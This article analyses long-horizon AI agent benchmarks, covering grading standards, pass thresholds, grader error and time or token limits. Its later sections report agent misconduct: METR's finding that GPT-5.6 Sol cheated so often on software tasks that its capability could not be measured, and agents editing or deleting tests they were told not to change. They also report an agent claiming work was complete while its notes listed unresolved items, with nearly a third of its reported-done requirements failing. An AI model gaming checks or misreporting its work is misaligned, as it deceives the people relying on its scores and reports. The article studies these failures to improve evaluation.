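The larger number of requirements can't account for a decline this steep. In HORIZON, GPT-5-mini's success rate on robot tasks fell from 92.6% to 40.7% at the first increase in length. If the short tasks didn't affect each other, it would take about 12 of them in a row to lower the success rate that much.

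Robot tasks do affect each other, though. An arm reaching for one cube can knock over another, and it can't pick up a second cube while holding the first. The model also had to write its whole plan of movements before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't see that a cube had fallen and pick it up again. This tests planning without feedback and is weak evidence about agents that can observe the result of each step. The sample was also small. The averages and their spread fit nine tasks per level with three runs each, so each figure in the table would come from 27 runs.

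With a constant error rate per step, success falls most steeply at the beginning and then levels off. In the other curves, a plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that the later steps were riskier than the early ones, or that the agents ran into a limit. The run in the online shop had a limit of 60 steps. If that limit stayed the same when the researchers joined several tasks together, it caused some of the drop on web tasks.

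HORIZON's comparison between levels does not isolate the effect of length. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe the task sets as nested, so each level keeps all the tasks from the level below and adds longer ones. This keeps the type of task the same, but a score for the whole set mixes short tasks with long ones. If an agent completes all ten short tasks in a level and none of the ten longer ones, it scores 50%, which hides its total failure on the longer tasks. Depth extension also adds steps that later steps rely on, so length and dependence increase together. The results show that agents do worse on the extended tasks, but not how much of the decline comes from each.

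In the web, command-line and database domains, the two models' scores moved closer together after the drop. Wang, Bai and colleagues infer that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because any two models that fail almost every task will score similarly. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-5-mini was the small version of its generation, so the points where their scores dropped don't establish limits for current agents.

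### HandsOffBench: the same subtask alone and inside a project

A more direct test is to give an agent the same task twice, once by itself and once as part of something longer. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) does this with 32 everyday projects collected from people with different backgrounds. The projects are set in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that keep their data between actions. Each project has several subtasks, and later ones rely on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones. A run can take thousands of steps, and the graders check an average of 195 criteria per project.

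The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a more developed one. No model completed a whole project in any harness.

No agent completed a project, but the subtask success rates could explain this on their own. If a project had only five subtasks, and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would finish the project 0.8% of the time. Over 32 projects, it would complete 0.3 on average, so zero is the most likely result even if the agent works as well at the end of a project as at the beginning.

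The comparison between settings is stronger evidence. Chua had agents do some of the subtasks separately, graded the work by the same criteria, and found that they did substantially better than on the same subtasks inside complete projects. Stricter grading can't explain this difference, and neither can the difficulty of the subtasks, as long as the separate versions start from equivalent files and data.

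The remaining explanations are length and dependence, and this comparison can't separate them. An agent that reaches the tenth subtask of a project has a long history in its context, and it also has to use its own earlier results, some of which may be wrong. Suppose a subtask is to book a hotel near a venue the agent chose earlier. If it chose the wrong venue, it can make no mistakes in the booking and still end up with the wrong hotel.

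Two further versions of the experiment would help separate the effects of length and dependence. In one, the agent would keep its long history but receive correct results for all the earlier subtasks, so a drop in success would point to length. In the other, it would start with an empty history and the flawed results of an earlier run, so a drop would point to dependence. In the first version, the history would need to match the corrected files, because the experiments on cleaned histories showed that agents can do worse when their record doesn't match their environment.

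### ViBench 2.0: the effect of an all-or-nothing standard

Sometimes a strict standard explains the whole gap between success on the parts of a job and success on the whole job. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests whether agents can build complete web products for Replit, where people make software by describing it to an agent. The benchmark has 17 products, which grow over a total of 241 feature requests. An agent with a browser runs a set of test plans on each finished product, and the build passes only if every plan passes. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

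There are 544 test plans, or 32 per product on average. If each has an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 will pass 52% of the time (0.98³²). The best models did somewhat better than this, probably because their failures were concentrated in certain builds. So the number of requirements is enough to explain why a 98% score on test plans goes with a much lower completion rate. Length may still have done harm, though. Both figures come from the same finished products, so the 98% already includes any failures caused by agents working less well toward the end of a build.

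Over three releases of one model family, the success rate for building the benchmark's public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The length of the products therefore didn't impose a fixed limit on success, whatever made the first model fail.

### DeliverBench: building on one's own files

DeliverBench is a harder case because length, dependence and the standard all change at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues reconstructed its 11 projects from real materials with the help of 13 experts. The projects contain 150 subtasks in total, with 6 to 21 per project. New documents and feedback from simulated clients arrive during the work, and 423 of the 661 input files appear only after the start. The agent keeps the same workspace throughout. Later subtasks use the files it made earlier, and the benchmark never replaces a faulty file with a correct one.

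The grader scores each subtask when the agent submits it, and the average of these scores is the process score. At the end, the grader gives a final score to the whole package that the client would receive. For all seven systems, the final score was 11.3 to 18.5 points lower than the process score. Claude Opus 5, the best system, had a process score of 79.8 and a final score of 65.0, while GLM 5.2 had 63.0 and 44.5. The final score was lower in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project.

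Part of this gap could come from the different standards for the subtasks and the final score. The subtasks have 3,828 criteria. For the final score, the grader applies 1,150 of these again to the finished files and adds 313 criteria on whether the files agree with each other and 172 on whether the package is ready to hand over. Certain serious faults also reduce the whole project's score to zero.

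But the added criteria don't seem to be the main cause. Without the rule about serious faults, the systems averaged 50.9 to 73.0 on agreement between files and 56.1 to 74.3 on readiness. They averaged only 38.1 to 65.7 on the quality of the individual files, which the grader judged by criteria from the subtasks. Even the best score for file quality was 14 points below Claude Opus 5's process score.

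The 1,150 reused criteria may still be harder than the rest, for example because the files that clients receive come from the most difficult subtasks. A fairer comparison would apply the same criteria to each file when the agent first submits it and again at the end. If the scores fell, the agent must have damaged the file or failed to keep it up to date.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found several cases where agents didn't keep files up to date. In a financial due diligence project, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the new amount in a note about changes but left the old one in the spending schedule, where the calculations still used it. In another project, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote in its closing memo that some calibration data had arrived but left the missing data in its task list as the reason for the delay, so anyone following the list would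 ask for data the team already had.

These failures come more from dependence than from length. The payment schedule would have caused the same trouble in a project with two subtasks if the correction had arrived between them. Such failures are more likely in a longer project because it has more files to update and more times when something changes.

Working on the same files for a long time also gives an agent a chance to fix its mistakes. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it didn't submit a required workbook of transactions. During the third, it noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, so that later analyses could refer to it. Its final score of 84.1 was the highest of any system on that project. If every subtask had started from fresh files, the agent would have had no reason to rebuild the workbook.

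The size of the gap on any single project is uncertain because each system has only one result per project. On the due diligence project, Claude Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the subtasks and scored 54.6 on the final package, but a second attempt might have gone quite differently. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appears in all seven systems.

### Taking over a project with a long history

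Another way to study the effect of length is to reduce the burden that a long history places on the agent. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), coding agents take over a software project from someone else. They receive the record of earlier conversations, the project's files and a new request. To make the right change, they must work out which earlier requirements still apply and how the new request alters them.

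Across six combinations of model and harness, agents delivered everything required on an average of 4.95% of the 37 tasks. When Chen gave them a correct statement of the finished project's requirements, so that they no longer had to reconstruct these from the history, the rate rose to 8.11%. If every combination attempted each task once, this is an increase from 11 to 18 successes in 222 runs.

When the agents were given the correct requirements, 96.4% of the projects still built and 91.0% passed the tests of functions that already worked, but only 9.0% passed the tests of what the agent was supposed to change. Because the agents usually couldn't make the change even with a correct description of the result, having to extract the requirements from a long record explains only a small part of the failures on these tasks.

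## Deciding what counts as finished, and checking the verdicts

A completion rate depends on what counts as finished and how reliably the grader applies that standard, and either can change the score a great deal. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the payments company Stripe tested coding agents on payment integrations in November 2026, the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

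### How graders check the work

The most direct method is to inspect what the agent changed. After the run, a program opens the repository, database or calendar and compares its contents with what the task requires. Because the program checks only the result, an agent can pass using a method the designers never thought of. But the program catches only the errors it was written to check for. If it checks only that a meeting is in the calendar, it will pass an agent that also deleted three others.

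Some designers therefore also check for things that should not have happened. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies. In each one, an agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

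Graders usually check software by running tests, because two correct programs can look different. They hide these tests from the agent, which could otherwise write code that handles only the tested cases. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* reports an extreme case from a study in which AI systems built agents for 25 tasks. Systems that scored above 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Solutions that fit only the examples explain part of this drop, but some agents also failed to run properly, and 20 of the 50 attempts scored zero.

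A financial report or a legal contract has no tests to run, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. In DeliverBench, the benchmark of 11 professional projects, each criterion states a requirement, the files it applies to, the evidence to look for and a weight. Liu and colleagues report that experts then check that the criteria match professional practice, that the instructions ask for what the rubric rewards, and that evidence supports the expected answers. The experts also check that the agent could have met each criterion with the material it had at the time, because a criterion that rewards something the agent couldn't have known would measure luck.

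Applying a rubric to hundreds of files takes a lot of expert time, so many designers use a language model as the judge. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which has 100 tasks set in a simulated organization, one model grades every check. Human reviewers agreed with 93.6% of its verdicts on most checks, but with only 81.7% of those on whether the agent had kept confidences. Confidentiality is harder to judge because a message can give away a secret without stating it. When the judge was wrong in the reviewed runs, it was too lenient, so the reported pass rates may be too high. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the agents, and if both misunderstand a policy in the same way, the judge will approve the result.

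A judge is more reliable if it can examine the work itself. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, and its judge is an agent that inspects the final repository and uses evidence from running the code.

### Turning many checks into one verdict

Long tasks can have many requirements. The graders in HandsOffBench, the benchmark of everyday projects, check an average of 195 criteria per project. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 195 criteria, it will meet all of them in about 14% of runs (0.99¹⁹⁵). To meet all of them in half of its runs, it would need about a 99.6% chance of meeting each one.

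In real tasks, failures on different criteria are correlated, because one mistake often causes several. An agent that misses an email correcting a price will fail every criterion that depends on the price, and one that forgets to submit a spreadsheet will fail every criterion about it. Failures are also more common on harder tasks, which adds to the correlation.

As with errors per step, an average of 99% is therefore compatible with almost any completion rate. The figure of 14% applies only when failures occur at random. The completion rate is usually higher if failures cluster, and it can be lower if criteria compete, for example when an agent spends so long on one document that it has too little time for the next.

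The same arithmetic applies to the grader. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an agent has met, and these errors are independent, a perfect project with 195 criteria would pass only 14% of the time. In DeliverBench, Liu and colleagues compared their grader with human experts on three projects by one system and found agreement on 446 of 478 decisions (93.3%). That is adequate for an average score, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a strict verdict that needed all of those decisions to be right would be almost useless.

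An all-or-nothing standard makes sense when one fault cancels the value of everything else. An agent might find an invoice, check the amount and get the manager's approval, then send the money to the wrong account. It did three of the four steps correctly, but the company is worse off than if the agent had done nothing, so a score of 75% would be misleading. This is why Stripe's standard is easy to defend.

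All-or-nothing grading is arbitrary when the recipient could fix the fault in a minute. A 40-page market report with one mislabeled chart is still useful, yet a strict grader gives it the same score as an empty file. In such cases, the time a person needs to find and repair the faults would be more informative, but neither a completion rate nor a partial-credit score measures it.

Partial credit has its own arbitrary element, because the score depends on how the designers divide up the work. Suppose they replace the criterion "all five figures in the table are correct" with five criteria, one per figure. Under an all-or-nothing standard the result is the same, because the agent needs all five figures either way. Under partial credit, the table now counts five times as much unless the designers adjust the weights. Partial credit can also make an agent look close to success when it rarely finishes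 a task. In *ClawMark*, a benchmark of office tasks that run over several simulated days, the best weighted score was 75.8 out of 100, but the best strict success rate was 20.0%.

A pass threshold is a compromise between partial credit and all-or-nothing grading. In DeliverBench, a subtask passes at 90 points and a whole project at 75. Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.8 points on the subtasks but reached 90 on only half of them, and no other system reached that score on more than 36%.

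The choice of pass threshold can decide the result. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 195 criteria, it would meet all of them in about one run in 22,000, but at least 90% of them in more than 99% of runs. The same runs could therefore give a success rate near 0% or above 99%, depending on the threshold.

A threshold also lets an agent pass despite missing some criteria, as long as their total weight is small enough, and one of those might be getting the account number right. DeliverBench guards against this by reducing a project's score to zero for certain serious faults. For professional work, such a rule is probably better than either a pure threshold or a demand for perfection, though someone still has to decide which faults are serious.

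### SWE-CoWork

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, November 2026) shows how far apart the two scores can be for strong models. The benchmark contains 101 development assignments in 101 real software repositories, covering 11 programming languages and 12 fields of application. The agent works in a simulated engineering organization with 26 colleagues, each with particular responsibilities and limited knowledge. It has to find out what to build, write the code and hand over the result.

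The reference solutions to the assignments add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The agent starts with a note of just over 200 words and has eight hours to work. It can consult a project board, documents, chat histories and earlier proposals for code changes, but many of the requirements are spread among colleagues, six on average. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays these colleagues, who may know only part of the answer, send the agent to someone else or ask it to wait. Some of the documents describe plans that the company rejected long ago (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*).

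The grader runs private tests on the finished code. Many of them are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass once the new function works. To complete an assignment, the agent has to implement every requirement without breaking anything that already worked. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed fewer than 8% of the assignments:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests | Completed assignments |
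|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

GPT-6 Astra has a test pass rate of 62.9% and a completion rate of 7.9%. If tests were independent, those rates would imply only five or six tests per assignment. A change that spans 60 files almost certainly has more tests than that, so the failures must be clustered. A missing feature will usually fail all of its tests at once.

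Requirements are therefore a better unit than tests. In its final reports, Claude Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done, and 571 of them (69%) passed. If these come from one run per assignment, each run listed about eight requirements. An agent with an independent 69% chance of meeting each of eight requirements would meet all of them 5% of the time, which is close to the model's completion rate of 6.9%. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the requirements the model never reported, but it suggests that a moderate failure rate on each requirement, combined with a standard that allows no failures, is enough to explain the low completion rate.

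Xuan and colleagues also tested whether the agents failed because they didn't know what to build. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, so neither had to ask anyone. Both models' pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed more assignments.

The information helped the agents write more of the software, but most assignments still had at least one fault, and under the strict standard a single fault counts as failure. With 8 successes in 101 attempts, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, so a modest improvement might not show up in the count. Still, the result means that finding the requirements wasn't the only obstacle. Chen's results with agents that take over a software project suggest the same.

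Claude Opus 5.5 missed some requirements when questioning colleagues and failed to implement others that it had obtained. It sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of what its colleagues knew. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent had already obtained. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agent's behavior for this analysis, so the exact shares depend on its judgment.

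The model also stopped in 49 runs while part of the assignment was unfinished. Antipov describes one in which it said the work was complete although its notes listed eight unresolved items. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255, or nearly a third, failed their tests.

ORGWorld's standard is about as strict as SWE-CoWork's, yet the best model on it, Claude Fable 5.2, solved more than two thirds of the workdays. A strict standard alone therefore doesn't make scores low. However, the tasks are very different, and Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than the two leading models on SWE-CoWork.

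### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

Even with a sensible standard, a grader will sometimes give the wrong verdict. If c is the true completion rate, a is the share of good runs that the grader fails, and b is the share of bad runs that it passes, then the reported rate is

c(1−a) + (1−c)b

Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of failed runs and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones. On a hard benchmark with a true completion rate of 8%, the reported rate is 12.2%, and more than a third of the passes are wrong. On an easy benchmark with a true rate of 90%, the reported rate is 86%, and about a third of the failures are wrong. So checking the passes matters more on a hard benchmark, while checking the failures matters more on a nearly solved one.

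The best-known guide to these problems is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. It has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent succeeded. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems of each type in seven. They estimate that such flaws can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

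In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules don't allow, such as a refund on a nonrefundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. The benchmark checks the final state accurately, but this check can't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing. On the airline tasks, a do-nothing agent scored 38%, better than an agent built on GPT-4o.

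Loose comparison of answers causes similar errors. When a WebArena task asked how long a route takes, the agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader accepted this although the correct answer was 63 minutes. Software tests can also be too weak. Zhu, Jin and colleagues point out that the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of SWE-bench tasks, don't cover everything a correct repair has to do, so some incorrect repairs pass.

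OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark could reject correct solutions. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), it had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI kept 500 tasks. GPT-4o's best score on these was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The difference came from the choice of tasks, since the model was the same, but some of the discarded tasks may also have been harder.

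The screening missed some flawed tasks. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had serious flaws. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the audited tasks weren't a random sample, but the flawed tasks found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent can pass many of them only by guessing the missing detail or by having seen the published solution in training, so very high scores on SWE-bench Verified are partly evidence of memory.

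Some repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 addressed similar mismatches. An agent can also lose points by following instructions too literally. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* mentions cases from January 2026 in which the grader penalized agents for aiming for the score stated in the task.

Some checks for these problems are easy to run. A designer can confirm that an agent that does nothing fails and that a reference solution passes. Neither check finds tests that reject unusual but correct solutions, because the reference solution is the one the designer had in mind. To find those tests, someone has to read a sample of failed runs. Some benchmark builders go further and commission new tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers from the freelance network Toptal designed, built and verified every task.

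### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

The errors so far are accidents, but an agent can also produce a false pass by looking for a way around the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by METR, reports increasingly clear examples of this. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task within the expected limits.

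A year later, cheating prevented METR from measuring a leading model at all. OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's general release, and METR ran it on its suite of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. It then calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it would be expected to succeed half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

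| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range where it considers its tasks reliable.

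METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because a run that gets around the task doesn't deliver it. By this count, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But this method may underestimate what the model can do, because a run in which it cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without the shortcut.

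Leaving out the runs with cheating is neutral only if the remaining runs are typical, but cheating was not spread evenly over the tasks. For several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model, no runs remained. That is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

If runs in which the model cheated count as successes, the score measures how often the model can get the grader to approve its work. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore partly reflects how easy the tasks were to cheat on. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have cheated at a different rate on another benchmark.

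METR had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. This evidence is weaker than a measurement of METR's own. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

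GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case, but it was not the only model with this problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives a minimum for how often the agent had cheated in apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. According to Metavert, the figure comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and is at least 16% for tasks that take people more than eight hours. It is a minimum because reviewers can count only the cheating they find. If a model had a reported success rate of 50% on such tasks and 16% of those successes were false, its true rate would be 42%.

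False successes probably make up a larger share of the passes on long tasks, even if agents don't cheat more often there. Real successes are rarer, so the same number of false ones makes up more of the total, as in the hard benchmark example above. Agents also have more time to come across a flaw in the environment.

Breaking the rules doesn't always improve the score. In 94 SWE-CoWork assignments, the agent was explicitly told not to change existing tests, but in 15 of them it changed or deleted test code. The final verdict came from private tests, which gave some protection against false passes caused by such edits. A user who ran only the tests left in the repository would have had less.

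*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would make benchmark results easier to trust, but a lower rate of detected cheating could also mean that models hide it better. METR raised this concern in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where it found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and clumsily. To tell honest runs from well-hidden cheating, graders have to examine the trajectories of runs that passed, which can contain thousands of steps on long tasks.

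## Setting time and token limits, and reading timeouts

A grader judges the work that exists when a run ends, and runs on long tasks often end because the agent reaches its time or token limit. The completion rate therefore depends on these limits as well as on the standard for a finished task.

### Kinds of budget

Designers can limit wall-clock time, tokens, steps or money, and each limit puts different agents at a disadvantage.

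Under a wall-clock limit, an agent's score depends partly on how fast the provider runs the model. If one agent takes 20 seconds per step and another takes two minutes, a three-hour limit gives the first 540 steps and the second 90. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though Anthropic hasn't formally measured this effect.

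A token limit removes the effect of server speed, but it penalizes models that reason at length and harnesses that keep a long history. At each step, the harness usually resends the whole history to the model. If every step adds 500 tokens, an agent has used about 2.5 million tokens after 100 steps and 10 million after 200. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes about four times as many tokens, unless the harness shortens the history. Designers also count tokens differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) counts each token the model writes as two tokens, and each token of history that the provider has stored from an earlier call as a tenth of a token.

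A step limit doesn't depend on an agent's speed or wordiness, but it favors agents that do a lot in each step. Running ten commands takes one step if the agent puts them in a script and ten if it types them one by one. A spending limit penalizes expensive models, and its effect changes whenever providers change their prices. It suits a buyer with a fixed budget better than a researcher who wants to know what a model can do.

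Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats runs that reach the limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes for data-science tasks, counts a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has produced by then. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found that 11.8% of the graded timeouts in the Terminal-Bench trials they examined passed, though those runs would have failed under TML-Bench's rule.

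Agents often manage a budget badly even when they know what it is. Sonthalia and colleagues gave agents 5 million tokens and ten hours to label millions of items, such as product listings, and let them check at any time how much was left. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and 8 of those hadn't delivered the required file. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that made thousands of model calls and soon used up the remaining tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict how much more budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using up their budget on tasks they were unlikely to finish.

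### What a timeout shows

A timeout shows only that an agent didn't finish within the budget; it might have finished with a larger one. Statisticians call this a right-censored observation. If a test of light bulbs ends after 1,000 hours, we know only that a bulb still burning lasts longer than that. Unlike light bulbs, which all burn out eventually, some agents would never finish.

The share of runs that time out limits how much extra time could raise the completion rate. If a share s of runs succeeds and a share t times out, the completion rate with unlimited time lies between s and s + t. This assumes that agents which stopped on their own would still have stopped, and that more time wouldn't lead an agent to spoil work that passes. The more runs time out, the wider this range, and when it is very wide, the measured completion rate mostly reflects the time limit.

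A timeout also doesn't show why the agent was slow. The failure categories in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) let reviewers record a bug or a wrong answer alongside a timeout, because an agent can run out of time while working on something that was already wrong.

Partial credit at the cut-off gives some indication of how far the agent got. A run with 90% of the credit is probably closer to the end than one with 10%, although the last tenth may be the hardest. But a single score can't show whether the agent was still making progress. An agent that scored 30% may have earned it all in the first ten minutes and then repeated a failing command for an hour.

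Scores taken at intervals are better evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from the wrong colleague, and its score would not have risen during that time. But a score can also stay flat while an agent makes progress, if the checks pass only once the last piece of a program is in place.

The most direct evidence comes from rerunning the task with a larger budget, but this is expensive, and the new run may turn out differently by chance. Testing smaller budgets is much cheaper, because researchers can take completed runs and count only the successes that came before an earlier cut-off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), on security agents, recommends this method because it compares the same model on the same run. The method can't show what would have happened after the real limit, and an agent that knew about a shorter deadline might have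 worked differently.

### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Timeouts are unusually common on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. The tasks include reproducing published experiments, repairing a climate-data program and playing long games. Each task has several subtasks. At the end of a run, a program scores the subtasks and combines the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. A run passes if its reward is at least 0.95. The developers tested 17 models, 16 in the Terminus 2 harness and GPT-5.3 in Codex.

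The average run took 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes. The average time falls to about 83 minutes without Hy3, a model that averaged 176.1 minutes, well above the stated limit. Models did very different amounts of work under the same limit. MiniMax M3 took 314 steps in an average of 90 minutes, while GLM 5.1 took 120 steps in slightly more time.

The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks and got a perfect reward on 19.6%. The averages for all models were 6.4% and 3.2%, and ten of the 17 models had no perfect runs. Fifty runs passed and another 90 came close, with rewards from 0.75 up to 0.95, while 241 runs earned less than 0.05.

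Li and colleagues classified 660 unresolved runs by how they ended:

| How the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 518 | 79% |
| Agent stopped early | 124 | 19% |
| Harness error | 18 | 3% |

The 17 models made 782 runs on the 46 tasks, of which 50 passed and 732 were unresolved. The breakdown leaves out 72 of the unresolved runs, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. It may cover only 15 models, since the unresolved runs of Grok 4.5 (33) and either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (39 each) add up to 72. Timeouts make up between 71% and 81% of all unresolved runs, depending on how those 72 ended.

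Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finishing long work within the budget, not carrying out individual steps correctly. The timeouts alone can't establish this, because with unlimited time the average completion rate could have been anywhere from 6.4% to about 82%. The mean reward of the timed-out runs was only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, which suggests most needed much more than a few extra minutes. But the grader scored each run only once, at the end, so the results don't show whether an agent was advancing slowly or stuck. The developers had also adjusted the tasks using runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same time limit.

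In other benchmarks, timeouts are rare. Only 3.8% of runs in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reached its five-hour limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Even if all of them had received full marks, the overall mean would have risen by only three points, so the low scores must have other causes.

### False finishes

Agents ended 124 runs early on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues call 14 of these false finishes, because the agent stopped as if it were done and the reward was at least 0.75. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at a reward of 0.92 on a task to speed up a database program. The other 110 runs may include more false finishes, but when the reward is low, someone has to read the agent's final message to tell whether the agent thought it was done or had given up.

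Seven of the cases that Li and colleagues describe, each from a different model, come from one task in which the agent acts as outside counsel on four legal matters. The models stopped with rewards of 0.80 to 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues suggest that the models checked their work too little. That may be true, but seven models stopping at nearly the same point could also mean that the task has a requirement agents don't easily notice, so someone should check whether the instructions make it clear.

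A longer time limit would not have helped in these cases, because the agents stopped with time left. False finishes and timeouts with the same reward therefore need different remedies, although both count as failures.

### Version 2.0

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) doubled the time limit to three hours and had the grader score each run every 30 minutes. It kept the original 46 tasks, repaired some of them and added 31. In most of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of a scientific program's inputs and outputs and has to write a program that behaves the same way.

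GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of the 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 41.6%, and Kimi K3 came third with 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra's lead came from the reconstruction tasks, where it passed 24 of 30. It passed 13 of the other 47 tasks, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The regular scores provide evidence that the first version lacked. The mean reward rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. The median successful run took 57 minutes to pass, and 42% of the passes came after the first hour. Even in runs that never passed, every model had a higher mean reward after three hours than after one. Many agents, but not all, were therefore progressing slowly. Of 693 runs with a score at 30 minutes, 267 gained more than 0.05 afterward, and 60 of the 693 went on to pass. In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 below an earlier one, often because an agent in a game or puzzle had damaged its own position.

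Models failed some tasks for other reasons. Twenty-four of the 77 tasks were not passed by any model, and on nine of those no model got a reward above 0.2. Half of the 24, including eight of those nine, required the agent to find and repair faults in an existing program.

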